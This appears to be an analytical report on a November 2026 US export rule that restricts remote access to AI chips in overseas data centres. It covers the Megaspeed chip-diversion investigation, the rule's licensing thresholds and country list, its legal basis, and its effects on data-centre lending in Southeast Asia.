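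The fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that it would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. An honest cloud operator would describe its business the same way. Because renting to anyone was lawful, such a plan gave a seller no reason for suspicion and was good cover for a buyer who intended something else.

The charges are unproven. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. The police have seized or frozen assets worth more than S$56 million. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the prosecution is about alleged lies to suppliers, and a court could convict the defendants without finding that any chip reached China.

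The cloud operator is best placed to identify the final customer, but a customer can sign through a newly formed company or resell the computing to someone else. The landlord knows less about the customer but more about the hardware. Servers left in boxes use no electricity, so a landlord has reason to ask questions if a tenant takes delivery of thousands of machines but draws little power. Once the machines are running, the landlord cannot tell from the power bill who is using them.

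Under US law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so none of these companies can safely ignore warning signs. But before November 2026, operators had little legal reason to investigate customers who only rented computing, because renting it to a Chinese company was usually legal.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The US Department of Justice (2026) gave its account of the case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion revealed suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

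Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that police and customs officers were investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to those declarations.

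BIS officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day. The US departments call the inspection an enforcement action carried out with Singaporean law enforcement, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says it had not previously known of American interest in the company. Neither government disclosed what the inspectors found.

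Jensen Huang, who had recently returned as Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), he said that some of the computers Megaspeed had received were still in their boxes and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then decided to stop supplying the company. Huang could not say whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns. On the official timeline, Commerce had asked Nvidia for records the month before the sales ended, so Nvidia already knew that the government was interested.

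In February 2026 Singapore's police said they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given the police inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

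Singapore's police needed records from abroad to trace the servers, and found that Super Micro, the American server maker, gave them only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but says it has received little information or assistance about the company. This may be one reason why neither country has publicly traced the servers beyond Malaysia.

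After the June 2025 inspection, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the joint statement of November 2026 officially confirmed. On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. They include Megaspeed itself, a Thai company of the same name, and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Anyone supplying the listed companies with an item subject to US export rules needs a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing affects spare parts and many kinds of software as well as new chips, but it does not take away the chips the companies already have.

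Speedmatrix leased 18 MW of capacity from DayOne, the operator that had separated from China's GDS. Malaysiakini reported on 3 December that, according to Bloomberg's sources, DayOne was moving to end the lease after the listing. At 1.4 kW per chip, 18 MW could run about 12,900 H100s.

Another of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US restrictions, and that it would use every legal avenue to defend itself.

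### Allegations and proof

No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November 2026. A committee of government departments decides which companies go on the Entity List, and BIS based Megaspeed's listing on a "significant risk" that the listed companies are or might become involved in diversion, which is not a finding of guilt. On the public record, officials have established that servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and they suspect that some went further.

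Many of the more detailed allegations come from press reports. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) repeated several of them in October 2025, when he asked the Commerce Department to investigate. The department had been investigating since 2024, apparently without his knowledge. His letter says Megaspeed was spun off from 7Road, which it calls a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. It also describes purchases through a subsidiary of the US-sanctioned Chinese company Inspur, nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in boxes. The letter relies on a *New York Times* report for these claims, so it adds no independent evidence.

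Later disclosures support parts of this account. Jensen Huang's testimony confirms that some equipment was in boxes. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai Megaspeed companies, which suggests a connection with 7Road but does not establish who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

Ownership could decide the case even if every server is still in Malaysia. Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences from November 2023 onwards if its ultimate parent was Chinese, but not if 7Road had given up control before the purchases and no other Chinese company had taken over. The confusion over the headquarters test would be little excuse, because it began in earnest when BIS set aside the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month.

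The size of the purchases explains why investigators want to count the chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 million of hardware per MW, that much equipment would need about

$4,800 million ÷ $30 million per MW = 160 MW

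This is almost nine times the capacity that Speedmatrix leased from DayOne, so the DayOne site alone cannot account for the purchases. The gap does not show that any chips are missing, since Megaspeed may have leased space from other landlords, in Malaysia or elsewhere.

Boxed servers are similarly ambiguous. A company might be storing them because its building or grid connection isn't ready, which is a common delay, or a smuggler might be keeping them boxed to ship elsewhere. Idle chips lose value, so a cloud company would not normally leave a large number in storage for long. Investigators could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing delivery dates with the company's leases, power contracts and shipping records.

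Megaspeed denies the reports and says verifiable evidence does not support them. In a statement on 12 November 2026, it said it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. A complete inventory, checked against the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, could show whether any chips are missing, but not who controlled Megaspeed when it bought them.

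## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy thousands of American AI chips without a US licence and rent them to a Chinese firm. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought its remote-access rule into force and restricted both the purchase and the rental. The rule created two independent licence requirements. A supplier may need an end-use licence for a data centre in any foreign country, depending on the centre's customers. The country licence applies to chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

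BIS issued the remote-access rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer

A supplier needs an end-use licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5, the arms-embargo list, has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China.

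In 2023 BIS applied the headquarters test to companies that received chips. It now also applies the test to companies that use chips somebody else owns, even if they get access through an intermediary. Suppose an operator in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to an AI company in Hangzhou. Anyone who supplies the chips knowing of this arrangement needs an end-use licence, even though neither the operator nor the reseller is Chinese. The test would apparently not cover a start-up run by Chinese founders if it had its headquarters in Singapore and no parent in China.

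BIS expects data centres and exporters to find out who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that all data centres in Singapore will need to check that their clients are not shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the operator may not be able to see. A social media company could rank videos on a cluster during the day and train a chatbot on it at night, and the operator would have to rely on the contract, the customer's word or some way of monitoring the work.

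The end-use requirement still applies when the chips are built into a larger system. A foreign-made product can normally avoid US export controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that re-exporters cannot rely on this exception when anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. The requirement covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

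### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" is more than 12 million TPP. For the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, that means

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so an operator can provide 757 H100s without an end-use licence but not 758. At the 1.4 kW per chip assumed earlier, 758 H100s need about 1.1 MW, a thousandth of the capacity running in Johor in mid-2026.

The number is much smaller for newer chips because they can calculate very fast with 4-bit numbers, and TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds, without sparsity.

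| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 NVL72 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Vera Rubin, training speed | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 86 |
| Vera Rubin, inference speed | 50,000 | 4 | 200,000 | 61 |

Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds for Vera Rubin. The higher one, for inference, relies on a compression technique whose speed gain may not count towards TPP. A rack of 72 chips is under the threshold at the lower speed (10.1 million TPP) and over it at the higher speed (14.4 million). An operator can therefore rent at most one of these racks, and perhaps none, to Chinese customers without an end-use licence. The 100 MW site in the earlier cost example holds 409 racks.

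TPP measures how fast chips work, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it and gets about 255 times as much computing. The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes it as a total for the site and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

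Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily help, since BIS adds up the computing at "linked data centres". These are facilities that a network joins so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that provides Chinese customers with 300 H100s in each of Johor, Singapore and Jakarta is below the threshold at every site. If the three sites are linked, however, the total is

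900 × 15,832 = 14.2 million TPP

and the company's supplier needs an end-use licence. Large cloud companies are the most exposed to this provision, because they usually run their sites as one network. It is less clear what happens if three unrelated operators each rent 300 chips to the same customer and the customer distributes the work itself.

### Chips already in place

Most of the chips that Chinese firms were renting in November 2026 had arrived before the rule existed. BIS dealt with them in two ways.

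If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence. This applies even if nobody moves a server, because US export law already treats a change of end use within a country as an in-country transfer. It also applies to a company that took no part in the original purchase. For example, an operator that bought chips for Malaysian tenants would need a licence before replacing those tenants with a Chinese AI company.

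A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If it continues to serve them without one after that, it will "face future export restrictions". On this wording, applying within the 90 days is not enough, so an operator depends on how quickly BIS processes applications. The 90 days do not delay the rest of the rule, although some early press reports suggested that they did. BIS separately gave shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period, under certain conditions.

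### Shipments to five countries

A company now needs a country licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, regardless of who will use them. A Malaysian operator that sells 50 used servers to another Malaysian company therefore needs US permission. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

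Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive chips without a country licence, while a Japanese or Singaporean competitor in Malaysia cannot. In return, the government receives regular reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American companies submit these monthly, but Morrison Foerster reads the rule as requiring them from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. If that is right, a server maker in Taiwan that supplies Microsoft in Johor would have to report the shipment.

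The exclusion does not cover end-use licences. An American cloud company in Johor can import as many chips as it likes for non-Chinese customers, but like any other company, it needs an end-use licence to rent two Vera Rubin racks to Alibaba.

BIS will review applications for end-use licences case by case, with no presumption for or against approval, but its summary of the country licences included no such policy. When it extended licensing to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam in 2023, it announced a presumption of approval, but it had not then singled those countries out as diversion risks. An applicant in Malaysia with a clear list of tenants probably has a good case, but it has less reason to expect a quick answer because approvals in the Gulf came slowly.

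On paper, a Chinese company now has a better chance of using chips in Malaysia if it rents them than if it owns them. Under the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026, a Chinese company that wants to own chips in Johor still faces a presumption of denial. If it rents the same chips there from a Malaysian operator, the application gets a case-by-case review.

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Under earlier rules, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. It can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved or authorised list, or in certain other ways. BIS has now removed some of those other ways for designers that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in a place where AI chips need an export licence. The same change applies to packaging companies.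 A phone-chip designer in Penang, for instance, may find it harder to have its product made in Taiwan, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI. BIS wants to oversee companies that might have AI chips made in third countries instead of buying them from Nvidia.

### Four operators

The cases below show how the rule applies to particular operators, each of which wants to install new chips after 19 November 2026.

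| Operator and customers | Country licence | End-use licence |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Johor, no large Chinese customers | No, but reports | No |
| Malaysian operator, local tenants | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator, Chinese tenant above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Indian operator, Chinese tenant above the threshold | No | Yes |

A US cloud company that wants to fill a 100 MW building in Johor with 29,400 Vera Rubin chips needs no licence. This holds even if a Malaysian landlord owns the building, as long as the chips go to the American company. The company still has to screen its customers and add up what it provides to Chinese firms across all its linked sites. If the total approaches 12 million TPP, it can refuse further customers or seek an end-use licence.

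A Malaysian operator that wants 800 H100s to rent to a local bank, hospital group and university needs no end-use licence, because none of these customers has a Chinese parent, but its supplier must obtain a country licence. The same appears to be true of a university that wants a single server with eight H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, but it ended when BIS repealed that rule. The operator needs no new licence to keep using chips it imported before the remote-access rule, as long as its customers stay the same.

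**A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant.** Since 2025 the operator has rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company that trains language models. Those chips total 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. By 17 February 2027 the operator has to obtain an end-use licence, or reduce the rental to 757 chips and find other customers for the remaining 1,243. It would not need an end-use licence if the tenant used the cluster only to recommend products in an online shop. Either way, it would need a country licence to add chips for this tenant. If a Chinese tenant wants to bring its own servers into a landlord's data centre, the supplier of those servers needs a licence, as it has since 2023.

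**An Indian operator with a Chinese tenant.** India is not one of the five countries, so an operator in Andhra Pradesh can import chips for Indian customers without a licence. But the end-use requirement applies in India at the same threshold, so the operator would not avoid the rule by offering the Chinese company the 1,243 H100s that the Malaysian operator had to withdraw.

But BIS is less likely to find out about the Indian rental. The Malaysian operator has to disclose its plans before it can receive any chips. In India the requirement arises only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer, or if the operator later changes the use of its chips and applies for permission. An operator that conceals its customers would break the law in both countries, but in Malaysia it would also have to mislead BIS on a licence application.

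The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents computing from a data centre in the United States, such as one in Virginia. BIS wrote the end-use requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers to overseas data centres, and delivering a chip within the United States is none of these.

### The government's reasons

BIS calls the end-use requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that a Chinese company that needs a licence to receive advanced chips should not be able to use the same chips without one by leaving them in another country. BIS is concerned that computing on this scale can train or run models that help to develop weapons, carry out espionage and sabotage over computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. A rented chip is as useful for these purposes as an owned one, so the reasoning is sound. Excluding data centres in the United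 States is less consistent with that reasoning, although American authorities can inspect those sites and cut customers off more easily.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Stan quotes, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to process the applications and explain the rule's terms.

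The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. But the government had drafted restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, and was studying Chinese rentals by August 2026. The scandal may have determined the rule's timing, and perhaps who finished it, more than its contents.

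### Were these the right five countries?

BIS says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. It calls that risk "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another, which are different standards. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. A busy port or a large electronics industry does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

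The public record supports some of the country choices better than others. Singapore's prosecutors have charged companies over servers that went to Malaysia. The seven companies that BIS added to the Entity List in late November include Singapore-based Megaspeed, its Malaysian unit and a Thai company of the same name. The record contains much less about Indonesia and Brazil. BIS may have evidence that it cannot publish, or may have wanted to cover places where smugglers were likely to go next. If the second explanation is right, it is unclear where the list should stop, since a smuggler who can no longer use Malaysia can look for any country without a licence requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, which partly addresses this problem but also means that an exempt country such as India cannot be sure of remaining exempt.

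A separate objection concerns the exclusion for American companies, which Garekar says creates a two-tier system in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The US government has some reason to treat them differently, because it can demand records from an American parent company and prosecute it at home. But a Singaporean bank's data centre is not obviously a greater diversion risk than an American company's, and the exclusion gives American firms a commercial advantage whatever its purpose.

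Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its companies. Garekar sees a tension between the rule and American efforts to win South-East Asia over to American technology. In its press release, BIS committed the United States to promoting that technology abroad for legitimate commercial use.

### Is the threshold too low?

The threshold is far below what a company needs to train a leading model. If 758 H100s run at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, they carry out

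758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that speed they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese carmaker or bank that wants to adapt an existing model could exceed the threshold without doing anything that BIS says it fears. The Diffusion Rule let a company without a Chinese parent import more than twice as much computing every year without a licence.

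Two arguments support a low threshold. First, BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and one modern rack can run a large model for many users. Second, a low threshold makes it harder to assemble a big cluster from small rentals. To get 75,700 H100s without an end-use licence, a Chinese firm would have to rent from 100 data centres that were not linked to one another, and it could not easily train one model across them.

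These arguments justify a low limit, but not 12 million in particular. BIS set the limit in TPP, so it allows fewer chips with each new generation, and a single rack of the next generation will probably exceed it on any measure. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for public comments. BIS could raise the limit or adjust it over time. But the 90-day deadline for existing services comes only 29 days after comments close, so operators may have to act before they know whether the limit will change.

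### Can BIS enforce it?

Country licences should give BIS a record it lacked of who wants large numbers of chips in the five countries and for what purpose. BIS can attach conditions, refuse applicants it does not trust and later compare the applications with what inspectors find. The end-use requirement is harder to enforce, because renting out chips leaves no trace in customs records and the company that signs the contract may be acting for someone else. BIS has left most of the work of identifying the real customer to the operators and their suppliers.

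Bureaucracy Times questions how much of the diversion problem new licences can solve, compared with better enforcement of the old rules. Diverting chips to China was already illegal, and a smuggler prepared to lie to Dell or Super Micro may also be prepared to lie on a licence application. This is a fair point about smuggling, but better enforcement could not have stopped most rentals, because the old rules allowed them.

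Honest operators will also need help with unclear terms such as "linked" and "indirect". The Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published ten days before the rule took effect. A small operator in Johor may find it cheaper to refuse all Chinese customers than to work out which ones it can serve.

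BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export system. This gives Malaysia and Thailand a reason to inspect data centres themselves. The threat will work better if the US shares information, but Singapore has already complained that it received little American help with its own investigation.

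A separate BIS measure that would extend trade-blacklist restrictions to affiliates of listed companies also complicates ownership checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that measure suspended until 10 January 2027. If BIS then lets it take effect, operators will have to check customers against a second ownership test in the middle of the 90-day period.

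### Can BIS regulate a rental?

In 2009 and 2014 BIS advised that selling computing over a network was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not overturn it entirely. Whether supplying or transferring a chip requires a licence now depends on what the data centre will do with it, but BIS did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The Export Control Reform Act covers the supply and transfer of chips and lets BIS restrict particular end uses, so BIS's authority over new shipments looks strong.

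BIS's position is weaker on chips that were already in place. If a Malaysian operator has owned its servers since 2025 and keeps serving the same Chinese tenant, it exports nothing and does not change how they are used. This may be why BIS threatened such operators with future restrictions instead of saying the service would be illegal. An operator that expects to need new chips or spare parts can hardly ignore the threat, however a court might rule on it.

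BIS made contestable claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal, and these could matter a great deal to an operator that relied on the 2009 opinion. A similar argument had arisen in the summer over Chinese subsidiaries that bought chips abroad. After BIS confirmed on 31 May that such sales needed a licence, officials disputed whether the law had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

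The lack of prior consultation is a weaker ground for a challenge. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies, but the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS issue rules without advance notice and comment. The Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but these claims are harder to win.

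Congress could settle the main legal question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. If it became law, BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, including the rental of chips that had been in a data centre for years. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, addresses diversion by requiring exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location. That would help an inspector establish whether a server was still in Johor, but the inspector would still need the operator to say who was using it.

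## Lenders, owners and tenants in Southeast Asia after the rule

The remote-access rule regulates chips, but some of its largest costs may fall on companies that own no chips. Most data-centre buildings in South-East Asia belong to colocation companies, which borrow from banks to build and repay the loans out of rent. If a tenant cannot get chips, or has to stop serving Chinese customers, it may no longer need the space, but its landlord would still have to repay the bank.

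### Borrowing against a lease

A colocation company typically signs a main tenant before it finishes a building, and uses the lease to raise a bank loan. A lease of ten or fifteen years commits the tenant to paying rent for most of the loan's life. *Data Center Securitizations* (2024), S&P Global's rating criteria for bonds backed by data-centre income, considers the lease income and, if the borrower owns the property, the proceeds of selling it. The tenant affects both, because a buyer would pay much less for an empty building. These projects also have high upfront costs and take years to pay back, so Ng (2023), in *Data Centers In South And Southeast Asia*, called control of borrowing one of the keys to containing the risk.

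The tenant has often borrowed too. A "neocloud", such as Megaspeed, buys Nvidia chips, installs them in leased space and rents out the computing power. If it bought the chips on credit, payments from one Chinese AI company may support both the neocloud's loan for the chips and the landlord's loan for the building.

The neocloud's bank can withhold its loan until the export licence arrives. If the licence never arrives, the neocloud buys no chips and the bank loses little. The landlord's bank, however, has usually paid out most of its loan by the time the building is ready for servers.

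Much then depends on who signed the lease. These leases generally require the tenant to pay for the space even if it sits empty, so a rich tenant without chips can still be a safe one. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could afford to pay for empty halls for a long time, but a neocloud with one Chinese customer and chips pledged as collateral could not. ByteDance raised $29.6 billion in September 2026, after banks had offered more than $30 billion for a loan that began at $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*.

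### How much capacity is linked to China?

The most detailed estimate is in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) by Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis. She finds that 84% of data centres in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are colocation sites and that companies built the other 16% for themselves. In the United States, self-built sites made up 48% of operating capacity in June 2026. American cloud companies pay for much of their construction from cash flow, bonds and private credit, whereas Southeast Asian landlords rely mainly on bank loans.

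Nobody publishes a list of tenants, so Garcia Herrero worked from the owners and tenants she could identify. She links 32% of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of capacity has Chinese links.

The difference between 32% and 63% is a measure of ignorance. If both figures have the same base, 31% of capacity has tenants she could not classify and 37% has no Chinese link. If the unknown tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, the total would be

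32 ÷ (32 + 37) ≈ 46%

Disclosed leases may not show Chinese companies' true share of data centre use. A Chinese company that rents through a neocloud does not appear on the landlord's lease, which suggests that the Chinese share is higher than the leases show. But American cloud companies often keep their leases confidential as well, so the Chinese share could also be lower.

Chinese use could also be below 32%, because a data centre can be linked to China through its owner or its tenants. Garcia Herrero treats Bridge Data Centres as China-linked because it depends on ByteDance, although the American firm Bain Capital owns it. If the estimate counts all the capacity of such operators, it includes space that other customers use. Some Chinese tenants also run online shops or social media on ordinary servers, which the rule does not cover. The share of capacity that needs an end-use licence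 is therefore probably smaller than the share with Chinese links, though Garcia Herrero expects the threshold to cover almost any AI data centre.

A separate estimate for Malaysia is close to hers. People in the industry told Teoh (2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*) that about half of the country's 1.4 GW, or about 700 MW, serves the Chinese market. This too is informed guesswork, because Malaysian law does not require operators to disclose their end users. Nvidia does ask its cloud partners for some information about customers, and limits Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer.

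Garcia Herrero also found that data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) since 2023. South-East Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Projects that earn over 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources account for only $3.6 billion, or 7.5% of the total, which she considers an underestimate because the data are scarce. Her 80% threshold would also exclude a building that earns 60% of its rent from ByteDance, although losing that tenant could ruin it financially.

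Chinese banks may be more exposed through loans to the tenants. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of ByteDance's September loan, which is reportedly meant to finance data centres in South-East Asia. ByteDance can repay that loan from its whole business, so it is much safer than a loan secured on one building.

### When a 100 MW building loses its main tenant

In a hypothetical example, a 100 MW building in Johor cost $1.14 billion without servers, the figure used earlier. The owner borrowed 70% of this, or $800 million, at 7% interest. Tenants pay $150 per kW a month, the bottom of McKinsey's range for large customers, and buy their own electricity. When full, the building earns $180 million a year. Staff and tax cost $20 million a year, and interest costs $56 million.

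The rent covers the interest as long as occupancy is at least

(running costs + interest) ÷ full rent = (20 + 56) ÷ 180 ≈ 42%

Repaying the loan in equal instalments over fifteen years raises the annual payment to $88 million and the required occupancy to 60%.

| Space still let | Rent | Left after running costs | Covers interest ($56m)? | Covers interest and principal ($88m)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
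| 100 MW | $180m | $160m | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 60 MW | $108m | $88m | 1.6 times | Only just |
| 43 MW | $77m | $57m | Only just | No |
| 30 MW | $54m | $34m | No | No |
| None | $0 | –$20m | No | No |

If a tenant with 70 MW leaves and stops paying, rent from the other 30 MW falls $22 million a year short of the interest alone, and would still fall slightly short at $200 per kW. The owner could lose a tenant with 40 MW without missing a payment.

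An owner with $28 million in reserve, equal to six months' interest, could cover the gap left by the 70 MW tenant for about 15 months. If a single tenant had leased the whole building and left, the reserve would last less than five months. Re-letting the 70 MW at 20% below the old rent would bring income after running costs back up to $135 million a year, 2.4 times the annual interest. Finding a new tenant quickly therefore matters far more to the owner than getting the old rent.

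An operator that loses a major customer may also still have to pay for reserved power and construction work, according to Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith in *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). For each $10 million a year of such costs, this owner has to keep nearly six more megawatts let. An exit fee from the departing tenant would help, but might not cover the loss.

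### Which loans have stalled

Banks became cautious before BIS announced the rule on 16 November. Teoh reported on 13 November that lenders had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian projects, and that bankers expected delays of up to six months. The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed had broken the previous weekend, and the industry was already expecting new controls. According to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026), a sell-off in AI investments had also made some lenders nervous, so the rule cannot account for the whole slowdown.

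Some banks had begun tightening their terms even earlier. Bridge had sold computing capacity at a Malaysian data centre to Megaspeed, and told its lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud provider, Zenlayer. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported on 18 November, citing Bloomberg, that Citigroup and JPMorgan later added a clause to a proposed Bridge loan making the borrower responsible for following US chip rules. The banks' New York head offices had decided on this before the scandal. The clause could let the banks declare a default over a breach of export law even if the rent still covers the interest.

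At that time, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said they had not changed their terms and that American banks faced the greater risk. A week later, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks were reviewing their data-centre clients, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The table combines these accounts with AsiaOne's and The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

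| Borrower | Loan | Site and customer | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Up to $6.6bn | Malaysia; ByteDance and others | Some lenders waiting for further checks |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1bn | Indonesia | Signed in September, nothing drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600m | South Korea; Xiaohongshu | Lenders asking whether it needs a licence |
| Aolani | $480m | Singapore-based; ByteDance | Several banks reconsidering |
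| Digital Halo | $372m | Malaysia; Alibaba and others | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300m | Thailand; Tencent | One private credit fund withdrew |

These loans total about $11.5 billion. None of the reports describes a borrower losing its whole loan, and nearly all the information comes from unnamed people close to the deals.

The country licence can delay a loan regardless of who the final customers are, as the case of Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia is helping to develop, shows. Its banks are asking whether it can legally import the chips and sell remote computing from Indonesia, and are considering what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws a licence. PaleBlueDot has its headquarters in California and plans a site in South Korea, which is outside the five countries, so only the end-use licence is in question, because of its Chinese customer.

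Purush expects lenders to require proof of a licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. If a neocloud fails to get a licence, banks may cancel the undrawn loan. Nvidia has offered some customers financial guarantees, commitments to rent computing and support for the chips' resale value. These offers could reassure banks about lending to a neocloud, but Nvidia cannot promise that the US government will grant the licence.

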